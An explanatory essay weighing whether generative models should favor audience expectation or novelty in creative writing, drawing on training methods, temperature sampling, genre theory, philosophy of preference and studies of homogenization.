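# Should generative models favor audience expectation or novelty in creative work?

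## What it means to favor expectation or novelty

A generative model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of existing work and uses them to produce new text, images or music. When people ask a model for a story, poem, slogan or song lyrics, they usually leave most of the choices open. The model can make the choices its audience would predict, or it can try something the audience has not encountered before. The companies that train models influence which of these happens, whether or not they mean to, because training shapes a model's default behavior, which is what it does when the user gives no direction.

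Given the minimal prompt "write a story", Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote about Elias, who has kept a lighthouse for forty years. The sea is as still as slate, and every night he climbs the obsidian tower's 212 steps to tend a captured nebula that glows in place of a lamp. The nebula is a nice touch, but most readers would accept the rest (the solitary keeper, the nightly ritual, the hushed tone) as "a story" without a second look. Models also reuse this material often. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) found a lighthouse in about half of 20,000 stories collected from four models.

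An unusual answer to the same request could consist entirely of notes that tenants leave on a shared washing machine. The reader slowly works out from the notes that one tenant has died and another has been replying in her name. Some people would like this much more than the story about Elias, while others would feel they hadn't been given the story they asked for.

### Whose expectations

Audience expectation is what an audience would predict, and readily accept, in a work of the kind requested. The person who requests a work and the people who read it may expect different things. A parent who asks for a bedtime story might be tired of dragons, while the child wants the dragon again. A copywriter who has seen many puns on "soap" might dislike another, but shoppers will see the slogan only once.

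*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how it wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes the people a model acts on behalf of, such as users, from others whose interests it should take into account. It also divides what a user wants into parts, including the immediate desire, the final goal behind it, and standards the user would never think to mention. In these terms, the shoppers' expectations matter to the model mostly because the copywriter's final goal is to sell soap. The copywriter's own boredom with puns is more like an unstated standard, and a model given only the request has to guess at both the goal and the standard.

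Askell and colleagues also note that someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from. The same is true of someone who asks for a slogan, so meeting expectations sometimes means offering varied options.

### What counts as creative

Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is both new and valuable, which they call the standard definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) traces the idea to Kant, who observed that "there can be original nonsense". A random string of letters, for example, is almost certainly new, but nobody would call it creative. Benedek (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Creativity*, uses the words "novel and effective" and adds that what counts as either depends on the time, the culture and the judge's background.

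Philosophers disagree about whether something must be valuable to be creative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to torture them. The device has no value, even to its inventor, but they think it could still be creative. This disagreement seems to matter less for a slogan or a bedtime story, which somebody wants to use.

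If value is part of creativity, a work can be creative and still meet expectations. It has to meet some expectations before anyone can appreciate how it breaks others. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) draws on earlier work by Ritchie to make a similar point, that one has to ask how recognizable a story is as a story before asking how novel it is. For example, the washing-machine notes work only if the reader sees that they form a plot.

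Whether an idea counts as novel depends on whom it is new to. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Margaret Boden distinguishes an idea that is new to the person who has it ("psychological" creativity) from one that, as far as we know, nobody has had before ("historical" creativity). Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep's healing power to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, but Boden thinks we have to credit the girl with real imagination unless an adult had been suggesting parts of the comparison to her.

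The distinction is awkward to apply to a language model. The girl counts as creative because she hasn't read the play, but a large model's training text very probably includes the play and many essays about it. For the choice between expectation and novelty, it is more useful to define novelty as how far a single work departs from what its audience has met before. The girl's line would be novel to her classmates but not to her English teacher.

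Boden also separates three ways in which an idea can surprise, and they differ in how much they ask of the audience:

- An unfamiliar combination of familiar things, such as a nebula in a lighthouse.
- A possibility that was always there within an accepted style, though nobody had noticed it. A story made of notes to neighbors might be one, since fiction in letters is an old form.
- An idea that the existing style ruled out, which requires changing the style itself. Boden's cases elsewhere include Schoenberg, who dropped the rule that a piece must begin and end in the same key.

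People who complain that a model's writing is predictable could mean any of these. A model could well produce many odd combinations without ever changing a form.

### Novelty and diversity

Novelty to each user is different from diversity, which is how much the works in a set differ from one another. If a model gives 1,000 users the same washing-machine story, and none of them has read anything like it, each user gets a lot of novelty but the set has no diversity. A second model might give each user a different stock plot, such as a locked-room murder or a Cinderella story. That set would be diverse, but hardly any of the users would get something novel.

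The two are easy to confuse, partly because a single user can't see the difference. Someone who asks for one story and gets one about Elias may find it fresh. They would notice the sameness only after asking for another story or comparing theirs with a friend's.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories and let some of them request opening ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated stories by writers who could request up to five ideas 8.1% higher on novelty than stories by unaided writers. But stories by writers with access to the model's ideas also resembled one another more. A model can therefore improve individual works while making the collection less varied, and someone who cares mainly about the individual reader will judge that result differently from someone who cares about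 the culture.

### How developers make an assistant

Several stages of training create the default that produced Elias, and much of the later argument is about what each stage contributes.

In **pretraining**, the first stage, the developer shows the model an enormous quantity of text and adjusts its parameters (internal numbers) so that it gives a higher probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of asking a base model "What is the capital of France?" It might well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the web. Similarly, a base model asked to write a story could write one, or it could continue with more homework assignments.

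Post-training is everything that turns a base model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose developers published the data and code for every stage, and reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text. Training the larger base model took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. Lambert expects post-training's share of computing to keep growing.

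Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token method on a much smaller set of requests paired with good responses. The model learns that an answer should follow a question. In the recipe that was standard when ChatGPT appeared, people wrote most of these examples, around ten thousand of them. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, mostly drawn from other models' outputs.

**Preference tuning** works from comparisons. A rater, who may be a person or another model, sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one. In the classic version the developer then trains a reward model, a separate model that gives any response a score *r*, so that the scores predict the raters' choices:

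probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the lighthouse story scores one point above the washing-machine story, the formula predicts that raters will choose the lighthouse about 73% of the time. Next comes reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. The assistant writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. Since the score is only a stand-in for what people want, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

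objective = average reward − β × distance from the starting model

Here "distance" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets how heavily it counts. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to write the highest-scoring kind of story every time, even if a quarter of raters would have picked something else.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular way to train a model directly on the chosen and rejected responses, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues used it for Olmo 3.

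Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate a particular text token by token, whereas preference tuning compares whole responses and also marks some to avoid. For creative work, this seems to be the stage where expectation and novelty are weighed against each other most directly, because someone has to look at two stories and pick one.

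**Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks** replaces the learned reward with a "deterministic rule-based verifier" (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). This is a program that checks whether a maths answer is right or whether code passes its tests. No such program exists for judging whether a story is good. The training still changes the parameters the model uses to write stories, so it could affect the stories indirectly.

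These stages simplify current practice. Lambert describes recipes in 2026 that use many rounds of training, or that train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one. Ettinger and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning to general chat, which has no strict check.

### Sampling and temperature

At each step in writing a story, a trained model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. This drawing, called sampling, is why the same request can produce different stories.

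Temperature is a setting that changes how adventurous the draw is. The model first gives each candidate token *i* a raw score *z*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities using the temperature *t*:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/t) / sum over all tokens j of e^(zⱼ/t)

For example, the next token might be the keeper's name, with only three candidates: Elias (raw score 3), Mara (2) and Oswin (0).

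| Temperature | Elias | Mara | Oswin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 26% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 55% | 33% | 12% |

Near zero, the software simply takes the most probable token every time. Higher values flatten the odds, and Oswin gets his chance.

Raising a model's temperature, sometimes called the creativity parameter, can make its writing more original but can also lower its quality. Peeperkorn and colleagues gave a version of Meta's Llama 2 the prompt "Write a story." and changed only the temperature. Human judges found slightly more novelty at higher settings, but the correlation was weak, and the stories became less coherent. The study used only one prompt and one model, which is now old. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025), which counts output as novel only if it is both original and good, found a similar trade-off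 in a different model. Raising the temperature first increased novelty by making the wording rarer, then reduced it as quality fell. The best setting varied by task.

This is unsurprising because temperature acts on one token at a time, not on the plot as a whole. It can therefore change the lighthouse keeper's name much more easily than it can change the story's subject to a washing machine.

### Four positions

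One position is that a model should give audiences what they expect, since someone who asks for a bedtime story usually wants a familiar kind of story and hasn't agreed to an experiment. The opposing view is that models should lean toward novelty, because a few systems now write for an enormous number of people and could otherwise give them all very similar work. Others think a model should aim for what people would want after considering the alternatives, which may differ from what they pick in a quick comparison. Some doubt that there is a general answer and would let the task and the user decide, so that a model would treat a condolence card differently from an experimental poem.

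Part of this is a disagreement about values, and evidence won't settle it. But each position also leans on claims about the world that could turn out false:

- Can anyone measure novelty well enough to train for it? If not, "favor novelty" may in practice mean "favor strangeness".
- Does preference tuning really narrow what models write, or were base models less varied than people suppose?
- Do people want the familiar, or do rating methods exaggerate how much they want it? The case for meeting expectations is much weaker if the ratings mislead.
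- Is creative work growing more alike as people use the same few models? The case for novelty depends heavily on this.
- Can training or prompting give people work that is both welcome and new? The more a model can do this on request, the less hangs on its default, at least for users who know to ask.

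## The case for giving audiences what they expect

The simplest case for meeting expectations is that a model should carry out the instruction it is given, such as "write a birthday verse for my sister." If someone orders a birthday cake and the baker delivers a savory one with anchovies, the cake may be more interesting, but it isn't what the customer ordered.

This argument is about who gets to decide, so it doesn't depend on the familiar work being better. Someone who holds it can admit that the story told in washing-machine notes is better than the one about Elias, and still think that the person asking should choose whether to get it. The objection is only to strangeness that nobody requested, so if the user writes "surprise me", an unusual story is the way to follow the instruction.

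### Three requests

Suppose a woman asks for a eulogy for her father, who drove a bus for thirty years and gave away tomatoes. The mourners will expect to hear who he was, probably with a story or two, and then a farewell. A eulogy in the voice of the bus might be remarkable writing, but she has to read it aloud, once, to people who are grieving, and she can't take it back if it goes wrong. The mourners also expect to recognize the man, so the eulogy should include details like the tomatoes rather than only praise that would suit any kind father.

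A bedtime story is meant to get a child to sleep. The parent is often reading it aloud for the first time, with no chance to check the ending. If the dragon dies on the last page, the parent may spend the next half hour calming the child. Expectations for these stories mostly concern the mood and the ending, so the plot can vary fairly freely. The dragon can run a laundry or be afraid of the dark, as long as everyone is safe at the end.

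The stakes are lower for a birthday verse, which should be short and kind, fit on a card, and probably rhyme. Free verse about mortality might be a better poem, but the user would have to throw it away and ask again. But rhyming "day" with "hooray" is familiar, and the recipient may well hope for a joke they haven't heard. So audience expectations determine the verse's form much more than its joke.

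In all three cases, expectation rules out some surprises and permits others. Anyone who defends this view needs to explain which surprises are permitted, and the most developed explanation comes from the study of genre.

### Genre as an agreement

In *Literary History as a Challenge to Literary Theory*, the literary historian Hans Robert Jauss (1970) calls what readers bring to a text the "horizon of expectations", which is the standard term. It comes from the reader's understanding of the genre, from the form and themes of works they already know, and from the contrast between poetic and everyday language. The opening of a work arouses expectations about its middle and end, which the rest of the work can fulfill, change or fulfill ironically.

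Readers need these expectations to make sense of the words. Bawarshi and Reiff, in *Genre in Literary Traditions*, retell an example from the critic Heather Dubrow. A paragraph mentions a clock that may be wrong, a dead woman on a bed, a figure leaving the house and a wailing infant. Readers of a book called *Murder at Marplethorpe* would treat the clock as a clue and the figure as a suspect. If the title were *The Personal History of David Marplethorpe*, they would assume the infant is probably David and wouldn't look for a murderer.

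Fredric Jameson, whom Bawarshi and Reiff also cite, describes genres as "social contracts between a writer and a specific public". In romance fiction, the terms are unusually explicit. The trade association Romance Writers of America, in *About the Romance Genre*, requires a central love story and "an emotionally satisfying and optimistic ending", but leaves tone, style, place and period to the writer. An ABC-CLIO guide to the genre compares the successful relationship to the solution of the crime in a murder mystery. Many readers may hold writers to even stricter terms, since EBSCO's *Romance novel* reports that in social media discussions they seem more attached to "happily ever after" than the official wording requires.

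Romance readers pay partly for the guarantee of a happy ending. They can worry about the lovers for 300 pages because they know the couple will be all right. If a model were asked for a romance and ended it with a funeral, it would break that guarantee, even if the ending were well written.

A limerick is defined by its form, which has five lines rhyming AABBA, with the third and fourth shorter than the others. Someone who asks for a limerick and gets an unrhymed one can reasonably complain, but the form places almost no limit on what happens in the poem. This suggests, as a rough rule, that a model should keep the features that define the kind of work and treat the rest as open.

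The contract is only a metaphor, and writers often break genre rules. Jonathan Culler, also in Bawarshi and Reiff, points out that a writer can write against a genre only because the genre exists, just as people can break promises only because promising exists. Breaking genre rules is therefore intelligible, and sometimes admirable. But a user who asked for a romance was relying on those rules, and from that user's point of view, breaking them is still breaking a promise.

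Jauss is hard to cite in support of this position because he thought a work's artistic value could be measured by how far it departed from its first readers' expectations. He called works that merely fulfill expectations "culinary". His main example compares two French novels about adultery from 1857. Ernest Feydeau's *Fanny* went through thirteen editions in a year and at first overshadowed Flaubert's *Madame Bovary*, whose impersonal narration put readers off. Flaubert's novel later changed what its readers expected, and they found Feydeau's flowery style unbearable.

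A defender of meeting expectations can accept Jauss's description of how people read without accepting his ranking. Flaubert wasn't writing at a reader's request, and the people who bought *Fanny* in 1857 apparently got the book they wanted. The example does show that literature would lose something important if writers produced only what readers asked for. Somebody therefore has a reason to write *Madame Bovary*, but it doesn't obviously follow that a reader who asks for *Fanny* should be given it instead.

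### Whose taste, and at whose cost

A novelist who defies her readers puts her own name on the book, and people can decline to buy it. Some will buy it because they trust her taste. But most users of a generative model didn't pick it for its taste, and whatever taste it has comes from its developer's decisions or from accidents of training. If a developer made it lean toward the experimental, the company would in effect be deciding that a very large number of people who ask for comfort should get something more challenging, and few of them would know about it.

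This argument also counts against much of what models do now. People who type "write a story" aren't asking for a lighthouse, yet Hamilton and Mimno found one in about half of the stories they collected. Readers would accept a lighthouse keeper, but they wouldn't expect one in every second story. A model that followed its audience's expectations would draw on the whole range of stories people consider ordinary, so someone who holds this view has no reason to defend repeated defaults such as the lighthouse or Elias.

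Then there is the user's time. Someone who gets an unwanted surprise has to read it, work out what went wrong, write a longer request and read the next attempt. Someone who wanted a surprise and got a dull story also has to ask again, so the cost runs in both directions. Let *p* be the share of people making a given request who want the ordinary version, *S* the cost of an unwanted surprise and *D* the cost of unwanted dullness. The ordinary version is then the better default when

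p × S > (1 − p) × D

If an unwanted surprise is four times as bad as unwanted dullness, the ordinary version is the better choice as long as more than one person in five wants it. For a eulogy, an unwanted surprise is probably much more than four times as bad. For a birthday verse, the two could be about equally bad, and then the answer depends on how many people want the ordinary verse, which would have to be measured.

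One weakness of this calculation is that *D* is hard to observe. A user will complain about a strange eulogy, but someone who gets an acceptable verse won't find out what else was possible. Estimates based on complaints would therefore understate the loss from dullness.

### What silence means

The argument from instruction doesn't settle what the user leaves unspecified. "Write a story" doesn't mention a setting, a character or an ending. Elias and the washing-machine notes are both stories, so either one follows the instruction, and "do what the user asked" gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

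The usual reply is that people convey more than they put into words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics* lists three rules of thumb that the linguist Stephen Levinson proposed listeners apply. One is "What is expressed simply is stereotypically exemplified". Levinson's sample sentence, according to a review on LINGUIST List, is "There's a blue pyramid on the red cube". A listener pictures an ordinary pyramid sitting on its base, and would expect the speaker to mention it if the pyramid were balanced on its point. Another rule, "What's said in an abnormal way isn't normal", covers the opposite case. For example, someone who asks for "something that is, technically, a bedtime story" is hinting that they want an unusual one.

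On this reading, a plain request is a request for the ordinary thing, and the user can cancel that assumption in a few words ("but make it strange"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, linguists dispute whether listeners make such assumptions automatically or work them out from context. The reply holds on both accounts, because listeners still fill the gaps with something ordinary.

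But even an ordinary joke or detective story includes a surprise. Someone who asks for a joke wants a punchline they don't see coming rather than the most familiar one. So even if a person who doesn't specify what they want is consenting to the ordinary, a model that always made the most predictable choice would misread the request.

Courts deal with the same problem when a contract leaves something out, and they fill the gap with a default rule. In *The Sound of Silence*, Barnett (1992) argues that such rules are compatible with basing contractual obligation on consent, though he considers working out the conventional meaning of silence a hard problem in itself.

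Legal scholars also have a rival idea, the penalty default, which *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) traces to Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner. The court fills the gap in a way that at least one party will dislike, which gives people a reason to spell out what they want. A model could likewise answer vague requests with something off-putting until users learned to be specific, but that would make it a terrible product. Because a model can get the same information by asking "who is it for?", the analogy doesn't weaken the view much, though it does show that filling gaps with the ordinary is only one policy among several.

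A more serious problem is that consent requires some idea of what one is consenting to. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar point out that consumers who don't read the terms of a transaction, and so don't know the default, can't know whether their silence will hurt them. A new user doesn't know that a story from the model is likely to include a lighthouse, and may not know that a story can consist of notes on a washing machine. Their silence can be consent to what they think stories are usually like, but not to a particular model's tendencies.

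The reply therefore works better for some requests than for others. Nearly every adult has heard a eulogy and knows roughly what they are leaving unsaid when they ask for one. The reply is much harder to apply to "Write a poem", because some people would picture rhymed quatrains and others free verse, and there may be no ordinary poem that they could have agreed to.

### Expectations that come from supply

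The other major objection is that people's expectations are shaped by what they have already seen. People expect birthday verses to rhyme largely because the verses they have seen on cards rhymed. If models now produce millions more rhyming verses, they will strengthen the expectation that was supposed to justify producing them.

John Kenneth Galbraith made this argument about consumer goods in *The Affluent Society* (1958), where he wrote that production creates the wants it then satisfies. He called this the "dependence effect". The Social Science Library's *The Dependence Effect* reproduces his image of a man who buys things to quiet the demons tormenting him. If the man had cultivated the demons himself, Galbraith writes, he might wonder whether the solution was "more goods or fewer demons".

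In *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster (1983) described a related problem in which people stop wanting what they can't have. He starts from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Judged only by the fox's preferences, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm, even though he says he doesn't want them only because he can't get them. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, and asks why satisfying wants should be the standard for social choice when the available options may have shaped the wants. Similarly, a reader who has only ever met tidy endings may say she doesn't care for the other kind, but that would be weak evidence that tidy endings serve her well.

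Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith that all taste has causes. *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) suggests that people's only innate wants are probably food, shelter and sex, and that they learn all their other wants from the people around them. Hayek wrote that his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope was "not original with myself", but he thought it absurd to call it unimportant for that reason. If learned wants didn't count, literature would be worthless, because nobody wanted novels before they existed.

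This reply is a good answer to the simple form of the objection. It also shows that the objection doesn't favor novelty. If having a cause discredits a taste, then a taste for experimental fiction is discredited too, because it has causes such as teachers and reviews.

Still, some causes of preferences do seem worse than others, and the fox has gone wrong somehow. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, locates the fault in covert influence, where the explanation for a preference is one that the person is necessarily unaware of. The fox's contempt for the grapes depends on his not seeing where it came from. The fault can't be that the preference has a cause, since every preference does, or that it formed unconsciously, since hunger and the wish to sleep do that every day without threatening anyone's autonomy.

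One test of whether a preference is a settled taste or only a lack of acquaintance is whether it survives learning where it came from. A romance reader who learns that the book trade defines the genre by its happy ending will most likely still want one, and many readers already know this. Someone who believes that poems must rhyme, because every poem a model has given them did, might drop the belief on learning why they hold it. The test is hard to run on real people because they often can't say why they like things.

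In 1961, Hayek also conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought no producer could, because each competes with all the others and because people learn from their neighbors as well as from advertisements. His concession matters more now, because competition is a weaker safeguard when a handful of models write for many people and often write alike. People still have libraries, films and friends, so no model comes close to determining what they want. But the strength of Hayek's reply to Galbraith depends on how much readers read besides what models write.

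The case for giving audiences what they expect holds well for eulogies and limericks, which are older than any model and familiar from many other places. It is weakest where people know a kind of writing mainly from what models have written for them, as could soon be true of toasts or personalized children's stories. A developer who takes this position seriously would have to judge expectations by what people read and hear elsewhere, because their reactions to earlier model output would partly reflect expectations formed by that output.

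## The case for novelty

People can want models to favor novelty and still accept that readers enjoy familiar things. Some think originality is part of what makes creative work worth having. Others point out that people can already find obvious ideas without help, or worry about the effects of one model writing for millions of people. These arguments support somewhat different policies, and someone could accept one without the others.

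### Originality as part of the value

Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement*, defined genius as the talent that "gives the rule to art". An artist who follows a rule that can be taught isn't showing genius, so Kant made originality the "primary property" of genius. He thought a student could learn everything Newton discovered, because Newton could show each step, but that Homer couldn't have taught anyone how his ideas came together because he didn't know.

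Kant also noticed that a poem with no fault of taste may be "very pretty and elegant" and yet "soulless", and so may a story or a speech for a festive occasion. That description fits many lighthouse stories. But Kant was writing about fine art. He put jokes and stories told at a dinner party among the "agreeable arts", which aim only at the enjoyment of the moment, and a birthday verse probably belongs with them.

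The Russian critic Viktor Shklovsky valued strangeness for its effect on the reader. The reference entry *Shklovsky, Viktor* describes the central principle of his 1917 essay "Art as Device" as *ostranenie*, or "making strange", which counteracts perception becoming automatic. One of his examples is a Tolstoy story narrated by a horse that can't understand why people call land and animals "mine". The horse's view briefly makes the familiar idea of property look peculiar to readers.

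Shklovsky's argument is easier to apply to a model than Kant's. Kant describes genius as a natural gift that a person has, and a model may have nothing like it. Shklovsky's example is a Tolstoy story in which a horse narrator makes property look odd, and the story would have that effect whoever had written it.

In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) draw a related distinction between aesthetic value, roughly how pleasing a work is, and artistic value, which depends on how much it enriches the reader's experience of its subject. Kitsch has plenty of aesthetic value but little artistic value. It relies on conventional form and on emotions nearly everyone shares, much as an Eiffel Tower fridge magnet relies on its owner's memories of Paris.

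In one study, 101 readers compared ten winning stories from a short-fiction competition with stories that GPT-4o wrote from the same premises. They picked the model's story as the kitschier one 59.5% of the time. The figure was 85% among readers who took "kitsch" to mean emotionally charged writing, but 32% among those who took it to mean bad art. Readers also generally enjoyed the model's stories more. If enjoyment is all that matters, that result counts against novelty, so the case for novelty depends on some other kind of value.

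Klinge and colleagues also think that models produce kitsch partly because they have no artistic intentions. If artistic value requires an intention, making a model's stories stranger won't supply that intention. Someone who wants novelty from models would do better to rely on Shklovsky, who considers the effect on the reader enough.

### What people can find without help

A copywriter who needs a slogan for soap can think of the pun on "clean" herself, so a model that suggests it saves her perhaps a minute. A good idea that she would never have had is worth much more, because the model's contribution is the difference between what it gives her and what she would have had anyway.

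She could ask for something unusual, but John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), gives a reason to think people will ask too seldom: "Originality is the one thing which unoriginal minds cannot feel the use of." If they could see in advance what it would do for them, he adds, it wouldn't be originality. The argument is condescending, and it's also dangerous, because a developer could use it to justify giving people almost anything they say they don't want. Still, it is hard for people to request a kind of story they have never imagined.

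*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models. The poems were often repetitive for common forms and topics, but their diversity approached that of human poems when the prompt was especially unusual. The paper recommends asking for unique content, which mostly helps people who already have an unusual idea and so need the least help.

This argument's weak point is that obvious things can be hard to do. The woman who needs a eulogy may know exactly what it should include and still be unable to write it that week, and plenty of people can't write verse that scans. They mostly want a competent version of the obvious. The argument is therefore stronger for ideas than for execution, and stronger for the copywriter than for someone who writes one poem every ten years.

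### One model, many readers

A model's repetitive habits can spread much further than those of a novelist who writes the same book twenty times. Klinge and colleagues cite estimates that companies used language models to help write 24% of their press releases in 2024, and that AI-generated pictures made up half of the photos on Adobe Stock in April 2025. AI-generated tracks were 28% of the new music uploaded to Deezer that September. These figures are more than a year old, and they count what people produced rather than what anyone read or listened to.

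Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, worry that when millions of people receive the same suggestions, they start from the same ideas. The suggestions influence how people write, and some of that writing may train later models. They point out that nobody has yet followed heavy users long enough to know the lasting effects.

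Mill's argument for "experiments of living" explains why sameness on this scale might matter. People can find out which customs are worth keeping only if somebody tries the alternatives. He expected few of these trials to improve on established practice, but thought that without those few, life "would become a stagnant pool". The same seems true of stories. Most odd ones are worse than the lighthouse, but genres such as the detective story began with somebody trying something new.

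Mill feared that people wouldn't notice a loss of diversity, because they "speedily become unable to conceive" it once they are no longer used to seeing it.

### A social dilemma

One might expect writers to correct this themselves, since nobody wants to sound like everyone else. A small example shows why they might not.

Suppose 100 writers sell stories to the same magazines, and a model offers each of them a typical draft. Taking the draft gains a writer 1, in saved time and smoother prose. It also costs each of the other 99 writers 0.02, because editors grow tired of that kind of story. If *k* of the others take the draft, a writer's results are:

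payoff from taking the draft = 1 − 0.02*k*

payoff from writing without it = −0.02*k*

| Others who take the draft | Taking it | Writing without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 50 | 0 | −1 |
| 99 | −0.98 | −1.98 |

Taking the draft is better by 1 in every row, so each writer takes it. When all 100 do, each ends at 1 − 1.98 = −0.98, instead of the 0 each would have had if all had refused. This is a social dilemma, in which the choice that is best for each person leaves everyone worse off. A single writer can't fix it by refusing, because she would end at −1.98.

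Some evidence supports both halves of the example. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, a model's ideas improved individual stories but made them more alike. Hauser describes "parallels to an emerging social dilemma" in the result, in University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity*. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) collected stories and scientific hypotheses that people had produced with and without a model, then mixed the two groups in different proportions to simulate growing use. As the share of AI-assisted work rose, average quality generally rose and diversity generally fell. Diversity fell most steeply when the simulated users copied the model's answer.

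Neither study measured how much one writer's draft harms another. The 0.02 is invented, and the result depends on it. The dilemma disappears if the loss to each other writer is below 1/99, or about 0.0101. At 0.005, for instance, all 100 writers take the draft and each ends at 0.505, better off than before.

The example also assumes that the hundredth draft does as much harm as the first, and that the harm falls equally on writers who refuse. The first few drafts might add variety if the model's stories differ enough from what people write. The example leaves out readers, who may like the drafts.

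Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, model the problem differently. In their version the cost falls only on writers who share the model:

cost to a user = γ × (1 − e^(−XΔ))

A writer uses the model only if the private benefit exceeds the cost in lost distinctiveness. That cost depends on how many other people use the model, how much the writer values being distinctive (γ), and how much more alike two of the model's outputs are than two people's (Δ). For smartphone slogans from GPT-5.4, the estimate of Δ was 0.331. At that value, the benefit would have to exceed 28% of γ with one other user and 96% with ten.

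In this version, crowding eventually makes the model less attractive, which limits how many writers use it. If the writers are all alike and care enough about being distinctive, they keep joining until crowding cancels the advantage, and they end up roughly where they started instead of at −0.98. But this happens only if writers can tell how crowded the model is, and someone who receives one draft doesn't see the other 99.

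Some of the harm may also appear later. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI systems train on earlier systems' output and lose diversity and accuracy. In this model, delegating work to AI is beneficial at first, but widespread use lowers welfare for the most important types of tasks.

A developer can change the dilemma in a way that no single writer can. If the model gave each of the 100 writers a different draft, they could keep most of the gain and avoid much of the crowding. But the drafts would only need to differ from each other, not be new, so a hundred different stock plots would be enough. The case for novelty itself rests on Mill's point that somebody has to try things that haven't been tried before.

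### Nonsense

Kant does not support pursuing as much novelty as possible. Because originality can produce nonsense, he required works of genius to be "exemplary" as well as original, meaning that others can use them as a standard. When taste and genius conflict in a work, he would rather sacrifice some of the genius.

Making a model's writing more novel can also make it less coherent. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tried two ways of making a model's stories less predictable, and both produced too many broken stories to meet the quality standard the study had set in advance. Unusual wording doesn't guarantee good writing either, since *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) found that rare phrases in model-written text often go with writing that makes less sense.

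A defender of novelty can reply that nobody has to publish the failures, since a model can write twenty unusual stories and someone can keep the best one. Mill also expected most experiments to fail. The difficulty is finding a good judge of the stories. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), the researcher Christoph Heilig found that OpenAI's GPT models consistently gave higher ratings to pseudo-literary nonsense, even with their reasoning features switched on. Having a person choose instead suits a copywriter who reads lists of slogans for a living, but not a parent who needs one story at bedtime.

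### Who pays for the experiment

Mill defended people's freedom to act on their own opinions "at their own risk and peril". Someone who asks a model for a eulogy and gets an experimental one is taking a risk she didn't choose, partly for the benefit of literature. Mill also wrote that an original person can claim only "freedom to point out the way" and has no right to force others to follow it.

Familiar work can also harm people without their consent, since the 99 other writers never agreed to lose 0.02 each. But the two harms differ in size, in whom they affect, and in how likely they are to occur. For example, two nearly identical eulogies in different towns harm nobody because no mourner hears both, while two nearly identical soap slogans compete for the same shoppers.

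The earlier comparison between unwanted surprise and unwanted dullness can take account of this. Let *E* be the harm that one more typical work does to everybody else. The ordinary version is then the better default when

p × S > (1 − p) × D + E

A more varied supply of creative work benefits people beyond the user, but the size of that benefit depends on the kind of writing. For a eulogy, it is close to zero and an unwanted surprise does great harm, so the benefit doesn't change what the model should write. For slogans and published fiction, it could be large enough to matter. A model can also reduce the harm of an unwanted surprise by offering the unusual version beside the ordinary one, so that the user loses only the time it takes to read both.

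### A new house style

If a developer rewards unusual stories and raters like the washing-machine notes best, the model may start writing about shared appliances for everyone. Readers would get used to the device, and Shklovsky's effect would wear off. Within a year, they would be as tired of laundry-room stories as they are of lighthouse stories.

Kant used the word mannerism for the "aping of peculiarity" by people who want to stand out but lack the talent to be exemplary. Mill saw a social version of this in fashion, where custom allows changes in dress "provided all change together".

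Asking a model to be creative doesn't reliably keep it from using clichés. *Galton's Law of Mediocrity* (2025) gave language models creative cues for writing advertisements. The ads became more like real advertising, but the models kept repeating familiar phrases and tropes.

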